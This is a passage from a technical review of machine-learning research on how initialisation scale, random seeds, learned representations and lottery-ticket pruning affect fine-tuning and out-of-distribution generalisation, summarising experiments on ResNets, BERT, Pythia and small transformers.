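A single network can also be in the lazy regime for some features and the rich regime for others. With c = 0.01 and λ = 0, the penalty near a weight of 1 grows roughly as the weight to the power 1.89 on a used coordinate and 1.27 on an unused one. A power of 2 spreads weight across coordinates, as the L2 norm does, while a power of 1 concentrates it on a few, as the L1 norm does. This network would therefore reuse many old features but add few new ones.

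These recommendations assume that pre-training found the true weights of its own task. If there was too little pre-training data for that, a negative relative scale can help even when both tasks use exactly the same features, because it makes pre-training errors easier to correct. The error calculations use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that isn't fully rigorous, but they agreed with simulations of networks with 5,000 inputs.

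### Tests on image networks and modular arithmetic

Anguita and colleagues then pre-trained ResNet-18 on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, and fine-tuned it on the other two. To imitate a negative relative scale, they shrank the starting weights of every part except the last stage and the head. This generally improved accuracy after fine-tuning, though the ranking of individual scaling factors was inconsistent. Increasing the scale of the whole network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the head before fine-tuning helped when the number of fine-tuning examples was intermediate.

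Smaller early layers still helped with a 60/40 split of the classes and when the researchers fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers. The benefit was slightly weaker with Adam. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of dimensions in the last stage's features, and nearly all the remaining dimensions were already present in the pre-trained features. This matches the prediction for the fourth regime, in which the network should select from its old features rather than replace them.

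They also pre-trained a different architecture, a small transformer, to add and multiply numbers modulo 33, 145 and 194, keeping only the remainder after division by one of these numbers. They then fine-tuned it on nine moduli. Three were the same as before, three were new but shared prime factors with the old ones, and three shared none. Smaller starting weights in the embedding, the layer that turns each number into a vector, generally led to lower error. Moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder. The fine-tuning task is addition in the paper's text but multiplication in a figure caption.

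These results support the claim that starting scale affects how well fine-tuning works, but they test the four regimes less directly, because the researchers could not control how many features the image tasks shared or how sparse they were. ResNets also contain batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs, so changing the scale of the weights before it mainly affects how quickly they learn. This mechanism differs from the one in the diagonal network.

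### Does lower fine-tuning error mean lower OOD error?

The theory measures error as the squared distance between the fine-tuned weights and the true ones. The inputs in its model vary equally in every direction, so this distance is proportional to the average squared error on new examples from the fine-tuning distribution, but it does not measure OOD error.

Part of the result still holds if a shift changes the inputs but not the true rule. If the shifted inputs have at most M times the original variance in any direction, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of M. A network with almost no error on the fine-tuning distribution will therefore also have low error under a moderate shift.

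The ranking of the regimes can change when the inputs shift. Suppose one network's weights are wrong by (0.3, 0) and another's by (0, 0.4). The first network has the lower error on the fine-tuning distribution, at 0.09 compared with 0.16. If the shifted inputs vary only along the first coordinate, the first network's error is still proportional to 0.09, but the second network has no error. If the true rule changes as well, even the bound no longer holds.

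### Simplicity bias

Sparse solutions can be especially fragile when several features predict the same answer. Neural networks often have a simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple patterns first and rely on them even when more complex ones are available. The diagonal network trained on (2, 1) shows one form of this bias, because with a small starting scale it relies almost entirely on the larger coordinate, even though both coordinates carry the same information in training.

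The sparse network, trained from a small starting scale, outputs 0.01 on the input (0, 1), where the larger coordinate is missing. A network trained from a very large starting scale outputs 0.4. If the answer should still be 2, both networks are wrong, but the sparse one is further off. If the second coordinate is irrelevant and the answer should be 0, the sparse network is closer. A small starting scale therefore helps under a shift only if the features it favours stay reliable.

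The starting scale also affects the single ReLU unit that Yoshida and Nitanda analyse. In their example, the correct answer depends equally on every input direction once all are scaled to the same variance. Under ordinary gradient descent, the smaller the starting weights, the closer the trained unit comes to being sensitive only to the direction in which the original inputs vary most. If the optimiser instead multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the input covariance, the unit keeps the relative sensitivities it started with.

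The difference would not show up in accuracy on familiar data, because the final loss is the same. Yoshida and Nitanda also found that a strong preference of this kind during a first task can discard information that later tasks need. In their synthetic experiments, the rescaling that treats all directions equally was better for transfer.

### Learning features that don't predict the label

A network can also learn features that are useless for the task. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies two-layer ReLU networks trained on data with core features, which determine the label, and background features, which are independent of the label and orthogonal to the core features. The networks learn the background features even though using them has no statistical benefit.

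This happens because ReLU units learn to respond mainly to one class. Consider a unit with a positive output weight. While an example still contributes to the loss, it pushes the unit's background weight up if it belongs to the positive class and down if it belongs to the negative class, but only if the unit is active. Suppose a background feature averages 0.5 in both classes, and each class makes up half the data. If the unit is active on every example, the average push is

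½ × 0.5 − ½ × 0.5 = 0

If it is active on 95% of positive examples and 5% of negative ones, the average push is

½ × 0.95 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225

The background weight therefore grows. The unit's random starting weights help decide which class it comes to favour, and training then strengthens that preference.

A unit's weight on a background feature does little harm until the background changes. Suppose a unit has a weight of 1 on both a core feature and a background feature, and both features equal 0.5. The unit outputs 1. If the background feature shifts to −0.5, the output falls to 0, even though the core feature hasn't changed.

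Zhang and colleagues prove that error on the training distribution can become very small while error under such a shift stays large, even with a limited amount of weight decay. In the same network without the ReLUs, the two classes' updates to the background weights cancel, so those weights stay small. Linear theories, including the one behind feature distortion, therefore cannot capture this failure. The theorem covers networks that learn features from a random start but doesn't vary the starting scale, so it doesn't establish that lazier training would be more robust.

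The evidence from deep networks is more indirect. Zhang and colleagues added red borders, unrelated to the labels, to CIFAR-10 images, and visualisations of a ResNet's features changed colour noticeably. They also trained randomly initialised student networks to reproduce the features of pre-trained teachers such as CLIP, using only in-distribution (ID) images. With a linear head, students and teachers had similar ID accuracy, but on the ImageNet shifts the students closed only about half of the gap in effective robustness between standard models and the teachers. The students did even worse on wildlife photographs and on DomainNet.

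Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to feature contamination. But training a student to copy a teacher's features on familiar images does little to constrain the student's features on unfamiliar ones, which could produce a gap without any contamination. Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that diverse pre-training keeps background features but represents them more linearly, so that they interfere less with the core features. They offer preliminary evidence for this but no proof.

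### Keeping old features while learning a new one

Pre-training can also give a model useful features that the fine-tuning task doesn't need. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) ask when such features survive. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on the answers of a weaker, specialised model outperforms the weaker model.

The strong model is a two-layer network that predicts a reward, a score for the quality of a response. The reward is a sum of several components, each depending on one direction in the input space. Pre-training has given each component its own group of hidden units and narrowed its direction to a small subspace. Fine-tuning on one target component then has to find the exact direction within that subspace.

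Awano and Suzuki prove that the network can learn the target direction while the units for the other components stay close to their own directions. The result requires several conditions:

- Nearly all the fine-tuning inputs lie in the target's subspace.
- The other units overlap little with that subspace.
- Each of the other components has more units than the target, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.
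- The weak teacher is accurate on the target component, which must give the same value for an input and its negative.

The first two conditions work like the frozen subspace in a linear model, because inputs inside the target's subspace can't change the parts of other units' weights that lie outside it. The only exception is a step that rescales each unit's weights to length 1.

Awano and Suzuki also prove that standard fine-tuning can destroy the other features. Their version of standard fine-tuning uses inputs that vary in every direction and labels that come directly from the target component. If another component's direction is similar enough to the target's, many of that component's units turn towards the target and lose their original feature.

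They simulated two components whose directions had a similarity of 0.3 (1 means identical). With weak-to-strong training, the target units that met the theorem's starting conditions reached a similarity of about 0.95 to the target direction, and the other units kept a similarity of about 1.0 to their own direction. With standard fine-tuning, units for the other component reached about 0.8 similarity to the target direction before the target's own units had finished learning it.

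The two methods differ in their inputs, not only in the source of their labels. Real fine-tuning data are often narrow too, and ordinary fine-tuning on such data might preserve more than this theorem suggests.

The analysis covers only the first layer and doesn't measure OOD error. The weak teacher's answers contain no information about the other components, and Awano and Suzuki note that refitting the output layer to those answers would push the other units' output weights towards zero. The network would still contain the old features but would no longer use them in its predictions.

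## Why do models that differ only in their random seed generalise differently?

Two training runs with the same architecture, data and settings can produce networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, even if the runs differ only in their random seed. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, mainly the starting weights and the order of the examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute these differences to underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new ID data. Developers can't tell these models apart with ID tests, so arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which one they get.

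One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. These two settings fit the same early data:

| β | D | Early growth rate per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
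|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 days | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 days | 0.2 | 4.5% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted their epidemic model by gradient descent, the starting value of D, the average infectious period, influenced which pair of parameter values training reached. Some pairs that fitted the early data equally well predicted peaks in infections that differed by orders of magnitude.

Underspecification makes some runs fail and not others, unlike a bias in the data. If a misleading feature improves ID accuracy, training favours it in every run, so all runs should fail in similar ways. D'Amour and colleagues show the effect of underspecification mathematically for random-feature regression. Two models with different draws of the random first layer have the same ID error, but for each model, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely changes the other's.

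### How large are the differences?

D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, from scratch 50 times and fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from a single pre-trained checkpoint. The table gives the average accuracy ± the standard deviation between runs.

| Test images | ResNet-50 from scratch | Pre-trained BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
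| Pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

Changing the random seed affected results far more on some corrupted images than on ImageNet. The effect was much smaller on ObjectNet, where the standard deviation across seeds was half a point, compared with a 26-point difference between the two kinds of network. Networks that started from the same pre-trained checkpoint still varied with the seed.

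Some variation between runs is only noise from the test set, because two equally good models will rarely get the same number of examples right. On ImageNet, accuracy varied between runs about as much as it would if errors were randomly distributed. On ObjectNet it varied more than that, so some runs really were better than others.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) similarly separates test-set noise from other variation between runs, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on a paraphrase-recognition task. Allowing for test-set noise reduced the standard deviation in test error from 0.80 to an estimated 0.21 points for the smaller model, but only from 2.24 to an estimated 2.08 points for the larger one. These results were in-distribution, so a large model can vary substantially between seeds even without a distribution shift.

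The differences can be much larger under distribution shift. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence implies the other. Every run started from the same pre-trained weights, and only the initial random weights of the new head and the order of the training examples changed. Accuracy on new MNLI pairs stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%.

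They then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will conclude that it does. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object in this way, and from 5% to 55% on the broader category of pairs that share their words without one implying the other. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best runs did not handle the broader category well. The models were fairly consistent on the other five main categories.

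*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the more successful models and those relying on shared words lay in separate basins of the loss. The random choices in fine-tuning had therefore led to different kinds of solution.

D'Amour and colleagues also varied the pre-training seed. They pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times on MNLI. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS accuracy was only 0.07, so choosing the best model on MNLI would have been little help on HANS. Both seeds affected the HANS results. We can estimate the share of the variance that comes from pre-training with

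(F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

where n is the number of fine-tuning runs per pre-trained model, and F compares the variation between pre-trained models with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same model. For HANS, F was 4.95, which gives about 16%. On one set of misspelled sentences F was 25.11, which gives about 55%. These estimates are rough because there were only five pre-training runs.

### Initial weights and data order

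A single seed often sets both the starting weights and the data order, so comparing seeds doesn't show which of the two matters. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separates them in 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT across four tasks. The starting weights of the output head and the data order contributed about equally to the variation in performance. Some starting weights for the head did well on several tasks.

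Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, compared the two factors on OOD data. They trained 270 small transformers from scratch to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly:

- **Equal count:** accept a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** accept it only if every closing parenthesis also matches an earlier opening one.

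The training data contained strings on which the counting and nesting rules agree, such as "(())", which satisfies both, and "((()", which satisfies neither. The OOD strings, such as "))((", had equal counts but incorrect nesting. All the networks reached at least 99% ID accuracy. Li and colleagues counted rejecting an OOD string as correct, so a network that followed the counting rule scored 0% and one that followed the nesting rule scored 100%.

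Architecture and training settings, such as weight decay, strongly influenced which rules the networks tended to learn, and no one-layer network learned the nesting rule. But when both were the same, changing only the initial weights had a similar effect to changing only the data order. Either change often altered OOD accuracy by at least 10 points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90.

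The linear theory for squared loss doesn't account for the effect of data order, because under that theory the order of the examples doesn't affect which exact fit training reaches. Leftover random weights therefore can't explain why data order matters so much in these networks. The order must also affect what the network learns during training.

Some networks seem to have kept a rule from early in training. Eighteen of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay classified OOD strings by their first symbol alone, although this rule would have failed on the ID data. Many one-layer networks appeared to use the rule temporarily during training. Li and colleagues suggest that these 18 learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones.

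### Pre-training on a map of cities

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) studied the effect of the pre-training seed with many more runs. It pre-trained 278 small transformers that differed only in initial weights and data order. The training data were statements about 5,175 cities, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728", which gives the distance between two of them. The statements identify the cities only by code, so a network can learn their positions only from the relations between them.

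Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network on a new task. The network was given four cities and had to find the angle between the line from the first city to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The OOD test combined cities from both groups, so a network needed a representation of how the two parts of the map fit together.

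The final pre-training losses were all within a 5% range, but OOD accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Always answering with the most common angle would have scored 0.10. Yang and Park set a threshold of 0.205 for genuine generalisation across the groups, and only 62 networks exceeded it. The accuracies are slightly inflated because each is the network's best result during fine-tuning.

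Neither pre-training loss nor ID accuracy reliably predicted which networks would generalise. Of the 27 networks with the lowest loss, two were among the 15 that reached an OOD accuracy of 0.30, about as many as expected by chance. The median ID accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.89, and many networks that fitted the familiar examples well failed on the mixed ones.

The fine-tuning seed had a smaller effect than the pre-training seed. Across 43 randomly chosen pre-trained networks, each fine-tuned ten times, the pre-training seed accounted for 73.6% of the variance in OOD accuracy. In a separate test of seven networks chosen to cover the full range of results, it accounted for 89.9%. The fine-tuning seed mattered most for networks near the threshold, one of which scored from 0.09 to 0.31 depending on that seed.

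The 16% estimate for BERT on HANS suggests the opposite balance, so the small effect of the fine-tuning seed may not hold for other tasks. Part of the difference may come from the head, because each BERT run started with a new random head, whereas the fine-tuning seeds in the city experiment changed only the data order.

### Do good runs have good initial weights?

To separate the effects of initial weights and data order during pre-training, Yang and Park took ten runs and paired each run's initial weights with every other run's data order. They pre-trained a model in full for each of the 90 new combinations, then fine-tuned it.

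Starting weights that did well with one data order did not tend to do well with others, which suggests that they were not good in themselves. The correlation between a run's original score and the average score of its starting weights with other data orders was −0.12. The correlation between the original score and the average score of its data order with other starting weights was 0.02. The best original run scored about 0.41, but its starting weights averaged 0.15 with the other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with the other starting weights. The two best new combinations scored 0.36 and 0.35, each higher than both of the runs that supplied its starting weights and data order.

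Good results therefore seem to depend on the combination of starting weights and data order. But Yang and Park trained each combination only once, and Kwok and colleagues found that tiny changes at the start of training can lead two copies of a network to very different solutions. Repeating the same combination with a tiny change to one weight might also have changed the result. If so, the starting weights and data order would not be specially suited to each other.

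### Supplying the true geometry

Yang and Park next tested whether representations, the internal states that encode the cities, explained the difference between good and bad runs. They first gave networks the correct geometry directly. A learned linear map turned each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers, which the network added to its internal state at every layer after the first, during both pre-training and fine-tuning.

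This raised average OOD accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90. Shuffling the coordinates, so that each city consistently received another city's position, left accuracy at 0.17, although the networks still fitted the ID task. The improvement therefore came from the correct geometry, not merely from having an extra label for each city. These networks were trained somewhat differently from the 278 runs, so their scores are comparable only with one another.

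### Copying a representation and copying behaviour

The researchers then tried to transfer a representation that a network had learned by itself. They trained a poor network, the recipient, on ordinary pre-training text while adding a penalty

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

Here h₅ is the internal state after the fifth of six layers, θ is the recipient's parameters, and θ_teacher is the parameters of the teacher, one of the best networks. The penalty pulls the recipient's representation towards the teacher's. The penalty remained in place during fine-tuning.

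For comparison, they trained recipients to imitate the teacher's behaviour instead, by matching the probabilities it gave to each possible next token. The table includes a third recipient whose pre-training text never related a city in the Americas to one elsewhere.

| Method | Poor network A | Poor network B | Network with separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.080 |
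| Copying behaviour | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Copying the representation | 0.280 | 0.271 | 0.320 |

Two networks can give similar answers but differ in what they can learn next. Suppose a network is trained on the distances between cities within each of two groups, but on none between the groups. It can store two accurate maps and place them almost anywhere relative to each other. Distances within a group will be correct wherever the maps are placed, but angles between the groups will be correct only if the placement is right.

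Ordinary fine-tuning could not easily repair a poor placement. When networks with separate groups were trained on the missing relations after pre-training, none of 25 runs passed the threshold on the angle task. Copying in the representation from a network that had learned both groups together worked, even though the examples for the angle task still never mixed the groups.

However, copying the representation before fine-tuning was not enough. Without the penalty during fine-tuning, network A reached 0.20, but further fine-tuning undid much of the gain and its score fell to 0.13. Network B reached only 0.10. Even with the penalty, the recipients remained far below the 0.90 that networks with the true coordinates achieved.

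### Fine-tuning with a limit on representational change

A network with a poor representation can still fit the fine-tuning examples by changing that representation. Yang and Park tested how much this mattered by fine-tuning all 278 networks with what they call representation regularisation, a penalty on the distance between each network's current fifth-layer state and its earlier state. They updated the earlier state periodically, so the representation could change, but only slowly.

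Most networks learned the ID task without the penalty, but adding it spread ID accuracy from 0.10 to 0.86 and raised the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy from 0.51 to 0.67. Networks with good representations could learn the task without changing them much, while those with poor ones struggled to learn it. ID accuracy under the penalty could therefore help identify promising networks without OOD data. These results agree with the theory of feature distortion.

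The penalty did not turn poor representations into good ones. In a test of four networks that used the pre-trained state as the penalty's fixed target, two improved to between 0.30 and 0.40, but the two worst stayed near chance. The penalty reduced forgetting in only one of the four, where the error on the original distance task fell from 435 to 183 map units. Too strong a penalty could also harm good networks by preventing useful changes.

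### Replication in language models

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment with Pythia, a family of language models with ten publicly available pre-training runs at each of two sizes, 160 million and 410 million parameters. They invented people, cities and countries, then fine-tuned the models on facts such as which city a person lives in and which country that city is in. For 240 of the 400 people, the training text also included questions about which country the person lives in. The OOD test consisted of the same kind of question about the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts they had learned separately.

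With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten smaller models and from 0.30 to 0.54 across the larger ones. The worst small model averaged 0.222 over repeated fine-tuning runs. Its average rose to 0.256 with a penalty that kept its tenth layer (of 12) close to that layer's earlier states, and to 0.403 when it copied a stronger model's representation at the same layer. Copying an early layer did no better than the penalty alone.

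For the 410-million-parameter models, which have 24 layers, copying layer 20 or 22 beat the corresponding penalty in 22 of 24 comparisons, with no overlap between individual runs. One recipient rose from 0.278 to between 0.47 and 0.56. Yang and Park had earlier tested shallower layers and stronger penalties and found no advantage from copying, so the method depends on careful tuning. Copying the teacher's behaviour again left OOD accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, even though student and teacher agreed on 92% to 96% of next tokens.

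The Pythia results support the claim that a representation can carry an advantage from one network to another, but the evidence for a sevenfold spread between seeds comes only from the city networks. Those networks were small, and their task relied unusually heavily on a single shared map. The spread could be smaller in large models trained on varied text, which can often learn the same relation from many kinds of examples.

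### Luck in the weights or in the representation

In the city networks, a good run's random starting weights lost their advantage when the data order changed, but its learned representation transferred much of its advantage to networks with other starting weights. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the representation built during pre-training, not from the starting weights alone. This differs from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which concerns sparse subnetworks with favourable starting values.

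The distinction between a lucky initialisation and a lucky representation depends on the stage of training, because the representation learned in pre-training is the starting point for fine-tuning, even if nothing in the original random weights predicted it. The BERT experiments show another source of luck, since networks with identical pre-trained weights generalised differently when their new heads and data orders differed.

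Yang and Park could not identify the property that makes a representation good. Simple summaries of its geometry, such as how many dimensions it uses, correlated only weakly with OOD accuracy after fine-tuning (at most 0.16 in absolute value). A linear probe trained to predict the answer to the angle task from each network before fine-tuning was a better predictor, but the 27 networks with the highest probe scores included only seven of the 15 best.

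## What do lottery tickets show about starting values?

In the city networks, good starting weights lost their advantage once the data order changed. Older evidence that particular random values can matter comes from smaller networks. Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that a randomly initialised network contains a winning ticket. This is a small part of the network that, when trained alone from its original starting values, can match the whole network's test accuracy in no more training steps.

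They look for tickets by pruning, which means setting weights permanently to zero:

1. Initialise a network at random and save the starting values.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest final magnitudes, typically 20% of those that remain.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
5. Train the survivors, with the removed weights held at zero.

Repeating steps 3 to 5 finds smaller tickets than doing all the pruning at once. Seven rounds leave about 21% of the weights, and fifteen leave about 3.5%. The mask is the record of which weights survive.

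Frankle and Carbin first tried this on a fully connected network with 266,000 weights, trained on MNIST. A ticket with 21% of the network's weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of the weights, test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%. In three small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best tickets were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the full networks.

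The control networks kept the mask but had new random values for the surviving weights. When 21% of the MNIST network's weights remained, the network with the original values learned 2.5 times as fast as the control and ended half a percentage point more accurate. With further pruning, the network with the original values didn't fall below the full network's accuracy until only 2.9% of the weights remained, whereas the control did so at about 21%. In two of the convolutional networks, however, moderately pruned controls did as well as the full network or better, so the mask was useful even without the original values.

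### Why larger networks need values from early in training

The original starting values gave no such advantage in larger networks with standard training settings. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) compared tickets with two controls, one that kept the ticket's mask but used new random starting values and one that removed weights at random.

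| Network | Weights kept | Full network | Ticket | New values | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 3.5% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% | 96.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% | 89.4% |
| VGG-16 with warm-up | 1.5% | 93.4% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 90.1% |

Raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training (warm-up) restored the advantage of the original starting values in VGG-16, an image network with 14.7 million weights.

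To explain the difference, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with different data orders and random image changes. They then looked for a barrier, meaning a rise in error along the straight line between the trained copies, as Kwok and colleagues later did. If the error hardly rises, the copies are linearly mode connected, and their starting weights are stable.

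The network b·a·x, which has to learn ab = 6, shows how this can fail. When training starts near (a, b) = (0, 0), tiny differences determine whether it reaches (2.45, 2.45) or (−2.45, −2.45). Both solutions fit perfectly, but the network halfway between them, at (0, 0), always outputs zero. When training starts at (1, 1), it reaches the positive solution despite small perturbations.

LeNet was stable from the start. The other full networks became stable later, after 3% of training for ResNet-20 and 20% for ResNet-50. Frankle and colleagues therefore changed step 4 to reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. The pruned networks became stable after 0.8% of training for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. The pruned networks began to match the full networks' accuracy at about the same points.

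A likely reason is that the mask records which weights were large at the end of one run. If retraining leads to a different solution, the mask may remove weights that the new solution needs. Once the weights are stable, retraining ends in the same low-error region whatever the data order, so the mask still fits. The experiments show that stability and accuracy appear together, but they don't prove that one causes the other.

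For ResNet-50, 5.5% of training is five passes through ImageNet, so the starting values that work, taken from that point, are already partly learned. Frankle and colleagues don't use the term "winning ticket" in such cases, because the weights are no longer a lucky random draw.

### Mask, signs and magnitudes

Each weight in a ticket starts with a sign and a magnitude. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) tested the two separately in the same kinds of small network as Frankle and Carbin. They replaced the surviving weights with new random draws, a reshuffled set of the original values, or a single magnitude for the whole layer. All three replacements did worse than the original values when the signs were random. When each weight kept its original sign, all three worked well, and even the single magnitude did as well as the original values.

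A weight's initial sign can determine whether a ReLU unit learns at all. Suppose the unit computes max(0, wx) and has to output 1 when x = 1. Training raises w from 0.2 to 1, but if w starts at −0.2, the output and gradient are both zero, so w never changes. A wide network probably has other units whose weights start with the right sign, but a heavily pruned one may not.

This result concerns the magnitudes of individual weights, not their overall scale. Zhou and colleagues set each layer's constant to the standard deviation of its original weights, which preserved the scale that helps determine whether training is lazy or rich.

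The mask also contains information about the task. Applying the pruning mask to an untrained network raised its accuracy on MNIST from about 10% to nearly 40%. When the mask favoured weights with large final values and unchanged signs, and the remaining weights were given constant magnitudes, accuracy reached up to 86% on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10. *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) reviews a stronger result, in which a large random network contained a subnetwork that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet without any weight training. But researchers find these masks using labelled data, so choosing a mask is a kind of training.

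Later studies disagreed about whether signs were enough. *Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) attributes some of the failures to normalisation layers, which have their own trainable parameters. Resetting those parameters removed the benefit of the signs. The researchers therefore trained the pruned network that supplies the mask and signs to tolerate a reset, by using a random mixture of its current and initial normalisation parameters at every step.

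They then gave new random networks the mask and signs of this trained network. With 27% of its weights, ResNet-50 reached 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.2% when the mask and signs came from the unmodified method and 75.3% for the full network. With 14% of its weights, it reached 73.7%, compared with 71.9% for the unmodified method.

Lucky random magnitudes are therefore unnecessary if the network receives a suitable mask and signs. However, Oh and colleagues took the signs from the end of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues used those of the original random weights. Oh and colleagues' result shows that a simple summary of a trained network can guide a new one, not that the random starting weights contained good information. Both studies measured accuracy on familiar kinds of images.

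### Tickets in pre-trained networks

When the starting point is a pre-trained network, step 4 returns the surviving weights to their pre-trained values. In *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, Kim (2026) used this procedure to remove half the weights from two pre-trained image networks, a ConvNeXt and a small vision transformer, and reset the new head to its original random values. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ConvNeXt ticket reached 97.9% accuracy and the full network reached 97.5%. The vision transformer ticket came within 0.3 points of its full network. ConvNeXt tickets also came within 0.3 points on flower species and 0.9 points on types of aircraft.

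A ticket with similar accuracy to the full network could still behave differently. Kim used the full network to set a confidence threshold that would send roughly the least certain 10% of images to a human reviewer, then replaced that network with the ticket. On Imagenette, switching to the ConvNeXt ticket changed 9.7% of the decisions to accept or review an image. Sparsity may not be the cause, since two full networks trained from different seeds can also disagree.

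Tickets can also be useful on tasks other than the one they were found on. Frankle and colleagues cite work by Morcos and colleagues showing that tickets reset to early values transfer between vision tasks. In *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts*, Desai, Zhan and Aly (2019) found tickets in one domain, retrained them in a dissimilar one, and concluded that the tickets had not simply overfitted to the first. Retraining on the new domain makes this an easier test than one of OOD robustness, where a model must handle the shift without further training.

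But one ticket may not suit every kind of input. *Routing the Lottery* (Stefański, Presta and Byra, 2026) finds separate tickets for different classes, clusters of similar inputs or environmental conditions. These tickets had higher balanced accuracy (which gives each class equal weight) than a single shared network, and used up to ten times fewer parameters than separate models.

*A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) lists several searches for tickets in pre-trained language models. But Du, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* that work on compressing models like BERT had mostly aimed at ID performance, and that very few studies had examined OOD data.

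### Robust subnetworks inside biased networks

A network that relies on a misleading feature can still contain a part that relies on the right one. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, trained networks on coloured digits in which colour was a misleading clue to the label. They found subnetworks that generalised better OOD than the full network, and they call the idea that such subnetworks exist the functional lottery ticket hypothesis.

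The search used data distributed like the OOD test data, so the mask could learn from it which features to keep. The result therefore shows that a robust subnetwork exists, but not that ordinary pruning would find it. Park (2023), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks With Contrastive Weight Pruning*, found that standard pruning methods leave a generalisation gap on biased data. Park's method instead uses the few training examples that break the misleading pattern, such as a cat photographed in a desert. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022) removes feature directions that it associates with misleading patterns. This method reached 93.42% accuracy on coloured digits, 0.62% below the paper's upper bound.

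These methods can remove a bad feature by pruning, but they need a network that has already learned something about the right one. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tested the search method of Zhang and colleagues on images made of two parts, where the simpler part predicted the label perfectly in training but not in the OOD test. The network ignored the other part completely, and its subnetworks did no better than guessing. According to the paper, the method needs some training examples where the misleading feature gives the wrong label, for example a feature that is right only 90% of the time.

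### Does pruning help or harm on corrupted images?

Pruning could in principle make a model more or less robust. It can remove the random initial weights that a linear model keeps on pixels that are always black in training, which makes the model less sensitive to noise in those pixels. But if a model computes x₁ − x₂, brightening both pixels equally doesn't change its output until pruning removes the weight on x₂.

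Experiments have also found that pruning can either improve or reduce robustness. *A Winning Hand* (Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2021) compared six pruning methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Methods that reset the weights or learning rate, or that search for a mask in a random network, could improve robustness. Pruning a trained network and then fine-tuning it reduced robustness, as did removing weights gradually during training.

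Other studies had found substantial harm from pruning. Hooker and colleagues, in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), compared groups of pruned and unpruned networks to find images on which the most common prediction changed. This can reveal harm to predictions on a small set of images, even when average accuracy barely changes. Diffenderfer and colleagues cite that study as finding drops of up to 40% on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet photographs.

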